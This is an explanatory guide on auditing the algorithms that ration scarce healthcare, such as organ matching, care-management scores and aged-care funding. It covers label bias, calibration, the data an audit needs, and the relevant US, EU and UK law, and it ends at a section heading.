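# Auditing algorithms that allocate scarce healthcare for bias and validity

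## How algorithms share out scarce healthcare, and what an audit of one asks

An allocation algorithm is a rule or model that ranks or selects patients for a healthcare resource too scarce for everyone who could use it. The resource may be a donated liver, a nurse's time, hours of paid help at home or a bed in intensive care. Some are statistical models fitted to past records, and others are points systems that a committee agreed on and a programmer coded. An audit is a structured examination of such an algorithm against evidence. It is one part of assurance, which covers all the methods that give others grounds to trust a system.

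In March 2024, about 7,400 people in the United Kingdom were waiting for an organ. Four or five people a day became donors and gave about 3.5 organs each, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Offering Scheme Algorithms*, the official record of the software that ranks the patients. Before that software existed, each organ went to the transplant centre closest to the donor's hospital, and the centre picked one of its own patients. NHS Blood and Transplant now describes that system as neither equitable nor transparent. Criticism of an allocation algorithm should take the older practice into account, because removing the algorithm would not end the shortage and somebody would still have to choose who gets an organ.

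Allocation algorithms turn up mainly in five places:

- When a donor's organ becomes available, a computer screens out the patients who could not take it and ranks the others, producing the list that American transplant staff call a "match run".
- Health systems and insurers score their patients and offer the highest scorers a place in a care-management programme, where a nurse or other worker helps them to stay out of hospital.
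- Governments turn an assessor's answers about an older person into a level of funding for home care, which in Australia is the work of what the Australian National Audit Office calls a rules-based algorithm.
- Insurers use algorithms to help decide whether to approve payment for a treatment or a longer stay, and there the scarce thing is money.
- In a shortage of ventilators or intensive-care beds, hospitals rank patients for triage, as teams in San Diego prepared to do in 2020 by estimating each patient's risk of death so as to save as many people as possible, a plan set out in *Optimizing Scarce Resource Allocation During COVID-19*.

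### The parts they share

Most of these systems have the same six parts: a pool of patients, measured inputs, a prediction, a ranking rule, a capacity limit, and human decisions afterwards. An invented patient, Joan Pratt, illustrates how the parts fit together. She is 71 and has heart failure and diabetes. She is one of 10,000 adults registered with a hospital network that can afford 300 places in a care-management programme.

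Joan is in the pool because she is registered. Her neighbour is just as ill but has not seen a doctor in years, so he is not in the pool, and no improvement to the scoring will help him. Getting into the pool can also take time. The Australian National Audit Office reported that about 113,150 Australians were waiting for an aged-care assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospitals. The algorithm had no information to use until an assessor had seen them.

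The inputs come next. The network's computer uses Joan's age, her diagnoses, her two unplanned admissions in the past six months and her one recent visit to an emergency department. A real programme in the Australian state of Victoria uses much the same list, according to *Implementation of a peer health navigator program*. Home-care systems depend more on human observation. The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's 400-plus-page *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) User guide* (2026) explains how to record whether a person can walk, bathe, dress, handle money and remember things. If two assessors would record different answers for the same person, the difference directly affects the result.

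A model calculates a prediction from its inputs. Joan's estimated chance of three or more unplanned admissions in the next 12 months is 32%, and the Victorian score estimates the same outcome. The measured quantity that an algorithm is built to predict is its target. Paulus and Kent (2020) explain in *Predictably unequal*, an article on fairness in medical prediction, that a figure like this is the rate of admissions among other people who resemble Joan on the chosen inputs, rather than a fact about her like her blood pressure. A model with different inputs would compare her with different people and might give a very different figure.

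The ranking rule puts the patients in order. Joan's network sorts by predicted risk, highest first, which puts her 340th. Organ schemes use more elaborate rules, parts of which involve no prediction. According to *How we match organs*, from the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), which runs the American matching system, the factors for kidneys include time on the waiting list, the survival benefit of a transplant, immune compatibility, distance, being a child and having once donated an organ. Somebody must decide how much weight each factor gets. In Britain, NHS Blood and Transplant simulated many versions of its schemes and showed the results to a working group of clinicians, scientists, statisticians, managers and patients, who looked for places where a version broke the principles they had agreed. Statistics can inform the weights, but deciding how much urgency should count against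 time already waited is a value judgement.

Capacity is the number of places, organs or hours available. The network has 300 places, so the score of the 300th-ranked patient becomes the cut-off, the score above which patients receive the resource. If the cut-off is 34%, Joan misses it by two percentage points. That threshold doesn't mark any medical difference between patients, and with 400 places she would have qualified comfortably with the same score.

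Nurses then telephone the 300 patients. Some decline and others never answer, so the nurses have to go down to the 352nd name to fill every place, and Joan gets an offer after all. Organ offers can also move down the list. The transplant centre makes the final decision, and if its clinicians turn the organ down, the offer passes to the next patient. A human decision that departs from the algorithm's ranking or recommendation is called an override. Some overrides are hard to see in the records. In a letter to the US transplant network, HRSA (2025), the federal health agency that oversees it, raised concerns about "open offers", in which a transplant programme accepts an organ for one patient and then gives it to a backup candidate. The agency feared that this practice could make match-run data unreliable, and auditors rely on that data.

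In Australian home care, by contrast, assessors have no legal authority to replace the algorithm's result, even when they judge it clinically inappropriate, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), a news report on an inquiry by the ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the federal government.

### Why fairness between people arises here

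Doctors often use predictions to make decisions in which patients aren't competing for care. For example, a doctor may calculate a patient's risk of a heart attack to decide whether a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, is worth taking. The patient has no reason to prefer a high or low estimate, because an error could leave her taking a drug she doesn't need or going without one she does. She and her doctor both want the estimate to be accurate. Paulus and Kent call such decisions non-polar. A clinical decision algorithm is a tool that helps diagnose or treat one patient without taking anything from another.

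Paulus and Kent call a case like Joan's polar, because nearly everyone prefers the result at one end of the scale. She would like to rank higher, and so would the person at 341. Some patients decline the place, but the case is still polar because an offer they can refuse is better than no offer. Paulus and Kent add that polarity can run the other way, when a high score brings something people want to avoid, such as quarantine or an investigation for child abuse.

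Fairness is an issue for the 300 places because patients' claims to them conflict. Paulus and Kent borrow from political philosophy the idea that we appeal to justice to settle what each person is owed when people want incompatible things, and to other values when their interests converge. With the statin, everyone wants an accurate prediction, so Paulus and Kent think it is enough to make sure the model is unbiased. With the 300 places, people would still disagree about who should have them even if the model were perfectly accurate. More data will not settle whether the network should favour the sickest patients or those a nurse can help most, or how large a gap between ethnic groups in who gets a place is acceptable.

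The same distinction affects which inputs a model may use. Paulus and Kent argue that where race improves a prediction for a non-polar decision, leaving it out makes decisions worse for every group, and often worst for minorities, because the model then mostly reflects the majority's outcomes. They distinguish this from using race to move someone up or down a queue for an organ, which they compare to using race to decide who gets a loan. They present the framework as provisional and acknowledge that it does not cover all the reasons people object to race in medical models.

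One practical complication they raise is that the same equation can have both polar and non-polar uses. Doctors use equations that estimate kidney function to set drug doses, which is a non-polar use, and to help prioritise patients for transplants, which is a polar one. An auditor therefore has to classify each use of a model. For example, a score that recommends a scan is a clinical decision algorithm when the scanner is idle half the day. If a three-month queue develops and staff book patients in order of score, it becomes an allocation algorithm, perhaps without anyone having decided that it should.

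### Bias, validity and two other terms

The goal of an allocation scheme is the factor meant to determine who gets the resource, such as need or expected benefit, whether or not anyone measures it. Joan's network wants to help the patients whom a nurse can keep well, but its model predicts admissions. Although the goal and the prediction are related, the difference between them causes much of the trouble.

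In an audit, bias means error that systematically affects one group more than another. One cause is too few patients from a minority in the training data, which an auditor can usually detect by checking the model's performance in each group separately. Label bias, which arises when the target differs from the goal by more in one group than in another, is harder to detect. Paulus and Kent warn that the data alone may not reveal it, because the flaw is in the outcome used to check the model. The auditor needs outside knowledge of how that outcome was recorded. The best-known case is a commercial score that American health systems used to find patients with complex needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The score predicted patients' costs, which were a poor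 measure of how ill they were.

A model is well calibrated when its predictions match observed outcomes among people with the same score. If the network's model is well calibrated, about 32 of every 100 patients who score 32% will have the three admissions. An auditor can check this overall and within each group. Calibration is useful, but a score can be well calibrated to its target even when the target is the wrong thing to predict.

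Validity is the broader question of whether a score does what its users think it does. For allocation, the demanding version is outcome validity, the degree to which the people ranked first are those who would gain most, judged by the scheme's goal. Suppose the patient ranked 12th is dying of a lung disease and will keep being admitted to hospital whatever anyone does. Joan, who is ranked lower, is admitted because she muddles her tablets, which a weekly phone call could fix. The model may predict both patients' risks correctly and still rank them in the wrong order, because Joan would gain more from the help.

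Showing that it did so is difficult because it depends on the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened to a patient under the opposite decision. Joan takes her place and goes into hospital once that year. Without the nurse, she might have gone in four times, or still only once. An auditor can't observe the counterfactual outcome for any patient, and can only estimate it by comparing groups of patients who were alike in other respects. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the quality of that comparison.

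### Three questions for an audit

People who call for an audit of an allocation algorithm often have different things in mind. It helps to separate three questions, because each needs different evidence and answering one well does little to answer the others.

*Does the system work as its operators have documented?* The auditor applies the written rules to known cases and compares the results with what the system produced. The auditor also checks whether staff use the system's results as the policy requires. The Australian inquiry largely addressed this question. The Ombudsman found that the department had administered its assessment system unreasonably and that public information did not adequately explain how answers turn into results. The department defended the system by citing 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023, but the Ombudsman pointed out that these involved earlier versions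 of the tool. On 6 October 2026, shortly before the report came out, the department published information about the algorithm that sets funding levels. The Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use this information to reproduce a result. As EconoTimes noted, the inquiry did not test whether the clinical results were correct, so it does not show whether the algorithm misjudges people's needs.

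*Does it treat groups differently?* The auditor needs each patient's group, their score, what they received and some independent measure of their need. A gap in who gets places is a reason to look further, but it may reflect one group's greater need. There are also several reasonable ways to measure a difference, and when need differs between groups, the groups generally cannot come out equal on all of them. *The Accuracy Trap* (2026), a paper on allocation under scarcity, says that most existing audit frameworks for public-sector algorithms concentrate on this question, and concludes that bias audits are "necessary but insufficient". For example, an honestly run lottery follows its documented rule and favours no group, but it would select 300 patients for Joan's network without regard to whether a nurse could help them.

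An auditor cannot judge whether an algorithm puts the right people first until somebody has stated its goal, and schemes often have more than one. UNOS writes that the candidates at the top of a match run are those in most urgent need "and/or" those most likely to survive with a transplant. These can be different people. *Utilitarianism and the pandemic*, in which ethicists propose a ventilator algorithm, states a clearer goal, which is to save the most lives. The algorithm therefore starts with patients who have the best chance of survival and need the shortest treatment, and an auditor can test it against that goal. In Australian home care, whether the algorithm puts the right people first is still an open question. Open Forum's commentary *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* notes that no studies have examined how well the assessments predict the services people go on to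 use or how they fare.

Where the goal is the greatest total benefit, the right order has an exact definition. Ferzana (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, sets it out for several resources at once; for a single resource it reduces to

$$\max_{x}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i\,\mathbb{E}[u_i] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i \le C, \qquad x_i \in \{0,1\}$$

There are $N$ patients and $C$ places. The term $x_i$ is 1 if patient $i$ gets a place and 0 if not, and $\mathbb{E}[u_i]$ is the health that patient can expect to gain from the place, compared with going without it. Under the formula, the $C$ patients with the highest expected gain get the places. Risk is not in the formula, so it matters only to the extent that high-risk patients also have more to gain.

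Ferzana compared the two orders on 500 simulated patients competing for 50 scans and 30 monitored beds. With equally accurate predictions, ranking by expected gain produced 18 to 25% more benefit than giving places to patients above a risk threshold. The simulation scored both rules largely on the quantity that ranking by expected gain maximises, so its win is unsurprising, and the size of the gap is not evidence about real hospitals. That evidence has to come from patients. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* looked for it in 2024 among people enrolled in Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Among the 30% at highest predicted risk of needing hospital or emergency care, the researchers compared putting the highest risk first with putting the largest predicted benefit first.

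## Scope, access to data and legal duties

An auditor needs records of the patients a programme passed over as well as those it enrolled. Many audits start without these records or a stated goal. The auditor therefore spends the first stage mostly working through contracts, minutes and database extracts, and this work largely determines what the later statistical analysis can establish.

### Goal, chain, groups and records

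The auditor first writes the scheme's goal in one sentence and asks the scheme's operators to agree to it before anyone looks at results. Operators who have already seen an awkward result may recall the goal differently. The sentence should name the resource, the people it is for and what puts one person ahead of another. "Improve outcomes for complex patients" is too vague, since almost any ranking would satisfy it. A ranking could fail to meet a more specific goal, such as "Offer the 300 places to the patients whose unplanned admissions a nurse would reduce most".

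Contracts, board papers and patient leaflets often state different goals for an algorithm. At Joan Pratt's network, the goal in the board paper might be to prevent admissions, while the goal in the leaflet is to help anyone with complex needs. If the managers won't choose between them, the auditor can test the ranking against both goals and report the managers' refusal.

Next, the auditor maps the steps from patient pool to service received. These are the six steps from Joan's case, plus one at the start for the people who ought to be in the pool and one at the end for the help that patients actually got. Counting each group at every step shows where its members drop out. Suppose that villagers are 20% of the chronically ill adults in the area, 16% of those registered with the network, 15% of the 300 highest scorers and 9% of those who ever speak to a nurse. Only one of the 11 percentage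 points lost arises at the scoring stage, so an audit of the score alone would find almost nothing wrong. Nakagomi (2026) similarly argues in *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* that even if a system allocates places in care programmes equally, enrolment also depends on contact, trust, language and the ability to find one's way around a health system.

The auditor first chooses groups by the characteristics that the law protects, such as race, sex, age and disability. The steps between the algorithm's output and the patient's care usually suggest other groups. If nurses offer care by telephone in English, for example, the auditor should add a group for patients who speak another language. The auditor should fix the list before seeing the results, because anyone who compares enough groups will find a gap by chance.

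Bias is hard to detect in small groups. In a lottery for 300 places, a group that makes up 4% of the patients would get 12 on average, but anything from about 6 to 18 would be unremarkable. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (Alu, Oluwadare and colleagues, 2026) reports a mock audit on 1,000 invented patients. The researchers trained two models to predict readmission within 30 days, then compared the share of readmitted men each model identified with the share of readmitted women. One model had a gap of 25.6 percentage points between the sexes, far more than chance would normally produce. The other had a gap of 5.5 points, and when the researchers shuffled the patients' recorded sex at random, a gap at least that large appeared more than half the time. The second model could still be biased, because a real gap of 5 points could easily go undetected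 in a sample of that size. Pooling several years of records helps, provided the scheme hasn't changed over that period.

Auditors should then request data on every step of the allocation process, with records as they stood on the day of each decision.

| Link | Records to request | What they allow the auditor to check |
|---|---|---|
| Patient pool | Dated list of everyone registered or referred; local population figures by group | Who never reached the algorithm |
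| Inputs | Values on the scoring date, blanks included; who recorded them and when | Whether staff measure some groups less often or less accurately |
| Prediction | Every patient's score, the model version, the exact target and the outcome that followed | Calibration, overall and by group |
| Ranking rule | Written rule, weights, tie-breaks and a log of changes | Whether the software follows the rule |
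| Capacity | Places available and the cut-off on each date | Who narrowly missed a place, and when |
| Human decisions | Offers, refusals, overrides with reasons, and appeals | Whether staff change the order, and for whom |
| Service received | Start date, amount delivered and later health, for people with and without a place | Who got help, and what difference it may have made |

A list of the people enrolled is the easiest file for the operator to produce, but it isn't enough. Suppose 500 of the network's 10,000 patients are in need, and 180 of them got one of the 300 places. The auditor can work out from the list that 60% of the places went to people in need (the scheme's precision). But the list omits the other 320 people in need, so the auditor can't work out that only 36% of those in need got a place (the coverage of need).

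Past scores are also often missing, because many systems overwrite them. Re-running today's model on today's records will not recover the ranking that staff saw last March. Alu and colleagues propose that the software log the inputs, model version and result at the time of each decision. They tested the idea only on synthetic data, but this kind of logging is ordinary record-keeping, and a hospital can do it without their software.

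If the operator will supply only part of the list, the auditor should press hardest for the target's definition and an account of how staff recorded it. The more usual advice is to ask whether the training data were diverse, the question Becker puts first in *Regulatory Gap in Health Tech*, an essay on allocation algorithms. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, give a reason to put the target first. They deliberately altered the training data in seven datasets, sometimes by removing people from a disadvantaged group and sometimes by changing that group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones (label bias), then tested the models on unaltered data. Removing people did less harm than they expected from the literature, while label bias mattered more, especially in combination with inputs that reveal group membership. None of the datasets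 came from a scheme for allocating care, but the result fits what went wrong with the American care-management score.

### What outsiders can test, and who gets in

Vendors often refuse to disclose a model's internals, but an auditor can still run useful tests without them. With data on each patient's score, group, service received and later health, the auditor can check calibration, compare groups and see whether the patients ranked highest were the sickest. If the operator agrees to run test cases, the auditor can submit pairs of invented patients who differ in one input and measure how much the score changes. When the rules are public and complete, the auditor can reimplement them without the original code and compare the results case by case.

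Without access to an algorithm's logic, an auditor mostly loses the ability to identify the cause of a bias. Alu and colleagues point out that outside audits take a lot of labour and can miss the root of a bias for this reason. An auditor who finds that one group scores low for its level of illness may be unable to tell whether the target, a missing input or a programming mistake is responsible. Losing access to the scores as well is much worse, because the auditor then knows only who got the service, and a gap between groups might come from the pool, the nurses or the patients' own choices.

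Access to data also depends on who conducts the audit. Internal audits are good for finding faults because a hospital's own analysts can open every table, and they can often get a fault fixed within weeks. But these audits do little to reassure the public, because the analysts report, directly or indirectly, to the managers who bought the tool, and people outside the hospital may never see the findings.

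A commissioned auditor gets access to data through a contract with the client, who pays for the audit. Such an audit is more likely to mislead because its brief is too narrow than because the auditor is dishonest. For example, a firm hired to check for racial differences in scores can truthfully report none even when the problem is in who gets referred. Before signing, the auditor should secure the right to publish the questions asked, the findings and a list of any records the client refused to provide. Readers of a commissioned audit should look for that list first.

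Outside auditors are the most independent, but their access to data is the least dependable. An ombudsman can compel an agency to answer. Academic researchers need a data agreement, which a health system can decline to renew. Campaigners use public-records law, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation did when it sued for records of an American pilot in which AI helps decide whether Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, will pay for treatments. Such lawsuits can't obtain records that an operator never kept. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on federal AI rules, notes that the Foundation's lawsuit worked because the government had checked its vendors and kept records of what it found.

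Nakagomi proposes that the operator make the first assessment and academic researchers audit it with independent analyses, because tracking health across groups for years takes data and methods that hospitals rarely have. This seems the best arrangement available for most schemes, as long as the researchers can publish without permission.

### Which methods answer which question

Methods of assurance differ in what they check, though vendors and officials tend to present any one of them as proof that a system is sound. An impact assessment, usually written before launch, forecasts whom a system might harm and sets out what the operator will do about it. A document review compares policies, contracts and technical descriptions with one another. A performance test compares predictions with outcomes. A conformity assessment checks a system against the requirements of a law or technical standard.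 Monitoring repeats some of these checks while the system is in use.

| Method | Does the system work as documented? | Does it treat groups differently? | Does it put the right people first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | No | Predicts where gaps may appear | Can record the goal, without testing it |
| Review of documents | Partly: whether a clear rule exists | No | Can reveal a target that doesn't match the goal |
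| Bias audit | No | Yes | No |
| Performance test | Yes, for claims about accuracy | Only with results split by group | Only if the outcome tested is benefit |
| Conformity assessment | Yes, against the listed requirements | As far as the requirements go | Rarely |
| Monitoring | Yes, over time | Yes, with results split by group | Only with a comparison group |

The last column is the weakest. A vendor could pass every check in the table, as operators usually carry them out, without anyone knowing whether the algorithm ranks patients in the right order. Finding out requires estimating counterfactual outcomes, which none of these methods routinely includes.

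Nakagomi's proposed impact assessment is a useful example because it is about how resources are distributed. Nakagomi, who works on social preventive medicine at Chiba University in Japan, bases it on what he calls the Redistribution-Translation-Accumulation framework. Redistribution means that an AI system changes which resources people have, including places in a programme. Translation means that it changes how much health people get from the position they are already in, for instance because a score underestimates the needs of one group. Accumulation means that both effects build up as the system's past decisions shape its future data.

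The assessment turns each of these into a question with suggested measures, data sources and someone responsible for answering it. Nakagomi applies it retrospectively to the care-management score that Obermeyer and colleagues examined. On redistribution, the health system would have used its own claims data before launch to forecast enrolment by group and compare it with clinical need, then regularly reported actual enrolment. On translation, the developer and the health system, observed by an independent auditor, would have asked what the cost prediction measures and for whom. On accumulation, the health system would have tracked enrolment through each update and recorded whether the system's output was entering new training data. Four events trigger a new assessment: a new or retrained model, a move to new patients or settings, drift in the data or users, and a breach of a preset limit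 for any group.

The triggers and named duties are the best part of Nakagomi's proposal. Nakagomi argues that the EU's and Canada's existing assessments largely cover a system before or at launch and don't systematically track what happens to different groups afterwards. The worked example is less convincing, because it is easier to design a check for a fault that is already known. Nakagomi writes that checking calibration by group on linked claims and clinical data would have exposed the problem, but this is true only if the auditor compared the scores with patients' health. Comparing them with cost, the score's official target, could have shown no problem.

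An auditor also has to look at the retraining data to find out which way the feedback runs. Nakagomi is concerned that patients whom the score excludes get less proactive care, cost less and so appear to confirm their low scores. In Joan's network the opposite might happen. If the nurse prevents her admissions, a retrained model may score patients like Joan as low-risk, and they would lose the programme that was keeping them well.

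Nakagomi presents the framework as a heuristic for generating hypotheses and does not claim to have validated it. The framework compares enrolment with need but does not assess whether the people enrolled benefit more than others would have. It is therefore a good plan for the second audit question but only a start on the third.

### The law in the United States

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule under it that includes § 92.210, on "patient care decision support tools" (official text on GovInfo). According to the National Law Review, the department's civil rights office first became aware of discrimination in such tools as a problem through possible bias in states' crisis standards of care, the plans for rationing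 treatment during the COVID-19 emergency.

The definition is broad. McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, a law firm's guide, notes that it covers "any automated or non-automated" tool, which includes both paper points tables and neural networks. The tool must support clinical decision-making. In the preamble to the rule, HHS included allocating resources to patients but excluded uses such as staffing, billing and appointment scheduling. The rule would cover Joan's network and a hospital's ventilator plan. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that the rule binds organisations that use the tools, including hospitals, other providers and insurers. It does not bind vendors merely because they sell them.

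Since 1 May 2025 these organisations have had two duties on top of the general ban. They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify. The first duty depends on inputs, but a score can disadvantage Black patients without using race if its target is biased. The general ban still applies to such a score, and the first duty covers many scores anyway because they use age or sex. But a hospital that checks the inputs only for race will miss the problem that made these tools notorious. The rule also does not require anyone to publish an audit or show that the tool puts the right patients first.

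Enforcement of § 92.210 is uncertain. Shortly before the deadline, the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* reported that changed priorities, a reorganisation and the removal of online guidance had made the department's intentions unclear. In June 2026 the department announced that it would not enforce parts of the 2024 rule that a federal court had struck down. Those parts, which are separate from § 92.210, extended the definition of sex discrimination, according to LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination*.

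A change to another law may matter more. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule that ends the use of disparate impact to determine discrimination under Title VI, the general ban on race discrimination by bodies that receive federal funds. Under the disparate impact doctrine, a neutral-looking practice can be discriminatory because it falls harder on one group, whatever anyone intended. Most bias in allocation algorithms is of this kind, since hardly anyone sets out to build a score that harms a minority. Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so HHS may now be less willing to act on an audit that finds a large racial gap but no intent to discriminate. How far the change limits § 92.210 itself is unsettled.

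The American transparency rules are also about to shrink. Under a 2023 rule, HTI-1, makers of federally certified health-record software had to disclose 31 facts about any predictive tool they supplied with it. Nonalgorithmic lists them by type: who built and paid for the tool, its purpose and intended patients, its known limits, its training data, how well it performed, and the plans for maintaining and monitoring it. According to HHS (2023), certified software reached more than 96% of hospitals. The rule still missed many allocation algorithms. It applied only to tools supplied as part of the certified software, and the definition in HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) covers models that "derive relationships from training or example data". That definition leaves out a points system agreed by a committee.

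ONC, which wrote HTI-1, has repealed these requirements in a rule called HTI-5 (*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ONC, 2026). Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the rule removes the disclosures and the duties to keep them up to date and to manage the tools' risks. The repeal takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's report to Congress on the rule, *Department of Health and Human Services*. As of 5 December, the old duties are still in force, so a hospital that wants the 31 facts about its current tools should download them before the repeal.

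When ONC proposed removing the disclosures, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR first interoperability*. According to Nonalgorithmic, its final reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the medical-device regulator and the non-discrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and some argued that the disclosures' real readers were the hospital teams who buy and oversee software.

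The commenters have the better argument about allocation algorithms. Doctors don't read a list of 300 names for a care programme at the bedside, so the fact that they don't read the disclosures on a ward proves little here. The device regulator doesn't review most of these tools. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 facts in their purchase contracts and again with every model update. A large hospital network can probably insist on that, but a small rural hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

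### The law in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act of 2024 lists as high-risk any AI that public authorities, or others on their behalf, use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public services, including healthcare. A separate entry covers emergency calls, ambulance dispatch and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". Both entries apply whether or not the software is a medical device.

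The Act may not cover every system that allocates care. Its recitals exclude software that only executes rules written entirely by people, so a committee's points system may fall outside the Act even when it decides who gets care. It is also debatable whether ranking patients who are already eligible, as an organ allocation scheme does, counts as evaluating eligibility.

The provider of a high-risk system must examine its data for bias and carry out a conformity assessment. In these two categories providers do the assessment themselves, so auditors should read the resulting certificate as a self-assessment. Public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use, setting out who is affected, the likely harms, the human oversight and the plan if something goes wrong. Ceccon and colleagues point out that the Act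 does not define how to detect bias in practice. A provider could comply by checking how many women are in the training data without ever questioning the target.

The Act as adopted set these duties to start on 2 August 2026, and gave public authorities until August 2030 for systems already in use. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main date to as late as 2 December 2027. An auditor should check the current consolidated text for the date that applies before telling a hospital that it is in breach.

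Britain has no equivalent statute for AI, so auditors there rely on general equality law. Under the Equality Act 2010, a rule that puts people of one race, sex or other protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. The rule need not be intended to discriminate, whereas American policy has moved towards requiring intent. Public bodies must also have due regard to equality when they make decisions. In *Bridges*, a 2020 case about police use of facial recognition, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty because the force never satisfied itself that the software was free of racial or sex bias. The court did not accept the supplier's commercial secrecy as an excuse. An NHS body that has never checked its ranking algorithm would have trouble arguing that its case is different.

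British government policy requires central departments and many of the public bodies attached to them to publish records of algorithms that affect the public. NHS Blood and Transplant has published one for its organ-offering software. Hospital trusts can choose whether to publish them. An auditor can file a freedom-of-information request for unpublished information, but the body can refuse on grounds of commercial confidentiality if the public interest favours secrecy. When a significant decision involves no meaningful human input, data protection law also gives individuals the right to have it explained, to have a human review it and to challenge it. Patients on a transplant list would struggle to use these rights, because a clinician makes the final decision.

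### The gap in medical-device review

Whether software counts as a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do. In the United States, a device is, roughly, something intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Becker argues that allocation algorithms fall well outside that definition because they concern the provision and administration of care. Congress has made part of this exclusion explicit in the device statute, which exempts software for the administrative support of a health facility. The statute's examples include population health management, determining eligibility for benefits, and analysing past claims to predict future use of care. The last example nearly describes the care-management score.

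The boundary is less clear than Becker suggests. A model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will deteriorate, one of Becker's own examples, could well count as a medical device when its maker sells it to guide treatment. If a hospital then uses it to ration ventilators, the regulator may never have examined that use. Scores sold for care management, home-care hours or payment approval most clearly fall outside the regulator's review.

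Becker argues for closing the regulatory gap because these tools affect who gets care, they can carry bias across whole populations, and vendors don't have to tell hospitals how they built them. Becker wrote before the 2024 non-discrimination rule, so "unregulated" is no longer quite right. The point about vendors will soon be as valid as it was then, because HTI-5 removes the main federal rule that required any disclosure from them.

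Becker concedes that an allocation algorithm does not carry the same risk to an individual patient as one that diagnoses cancer. Review takes money and time, and a small health system might respond by going back to informal judgement, which is harder to audit than a score. Device regulation also fits allocation poorly because the regulator examines a product before sale, when nobody knows how many places a hospital will have, where the cut-off will fall or what the nurses will do with the list. The regulator could check the accuracy of a prediction but would have no authority to decide whether the sickest patients should come before those who would gain most.

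That last objection makes device review the wrong tool for most allocation algorithms, though the harm Becker describes is real. The law would address that harm more directly if it required whoever runs the ranking to state its goal, keep the records listed in the data request above and let independent researchers use them. Vendors would also have to disclose the model's target and how they tested it, because a hospital can't share information it never received.

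## Checking that the score measures what the resource is for

Once the operator has agreed on a goal and handed over its records, the auditor can compare the goal with the model's target. The auditor finds out exactly what the model predicts, chooses a measure of the goal that doesn't depend on the model, and checks whether patients from different groups with the same score are alike on that measure. If they differ even though the model predicts its target equally well for every group, the score has label bias.

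Obermeyer and colleagues ran this check on the American care-management score in 2019, and their audit is still the one to copy. They had the scores, inputs and prediction target of a product in daily use, along with data on the patients' later health.

### Equal scores, unequal health

The researchers studied a large academic hospital's primary-care patients from 2013 to 2015. Of these, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. All had insurance. Each year the algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the year ahead. It did not use race. The hospital's system automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its care-management programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent their doctors background information and asked them to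 consider enrolment.

The programme was for people with complex health needs, so the researchers needed a measure of health. They counted each patient's active chronic conditions in the year the score covered. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients typically had to be sicker to reach the cut-off. A count of diagnoses is an imperfect measure because it depends on patients seeing a doctor, so the researchers also compared test results. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia. Given earlier research, the gap in diabetes severity alone implied a difference of about 30% in death rates.

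The programme could have distorted this comparison. If it had made its members healthier, their later health would have understated how much they needed it. The researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect. An auditor should run similar checks before relying on any health measure taken after the operator has allocated the places.

"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" also compared scores with costs, as a vendor normally would. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. By this test, the algorithm was well calibrated for both groups.

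The two comparisons have the same form:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid R, \text{White}]$$

Here $R$ is the score and $Y$ is an outcome. The equation holds if Black and White patients with the same score have the same outcome on average. It roughly holds when $Y$ is cost and fails when $Y$ is the number of chronic conditions.

Both results can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the average difference was $1,801 a year. Suppose two patients each have four conditions, and an accurate model predicts that the White patient will cost $12,000 and the Black patient $10,200. The Black patient ranks lower and might need a fifth condition to rank equally, even though both cost predictions are correct. More data or a better model would only have made the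 predictions match the spending gap more closely.

The researchers suggest that poverty explains part of the gap, because even insured patients may lack transport or time off work. They also point to distrust of the health system and to the way doctors treat Black patients. In one trial they cite, Black patients accepted more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor.

### Where the 46.5% comes from

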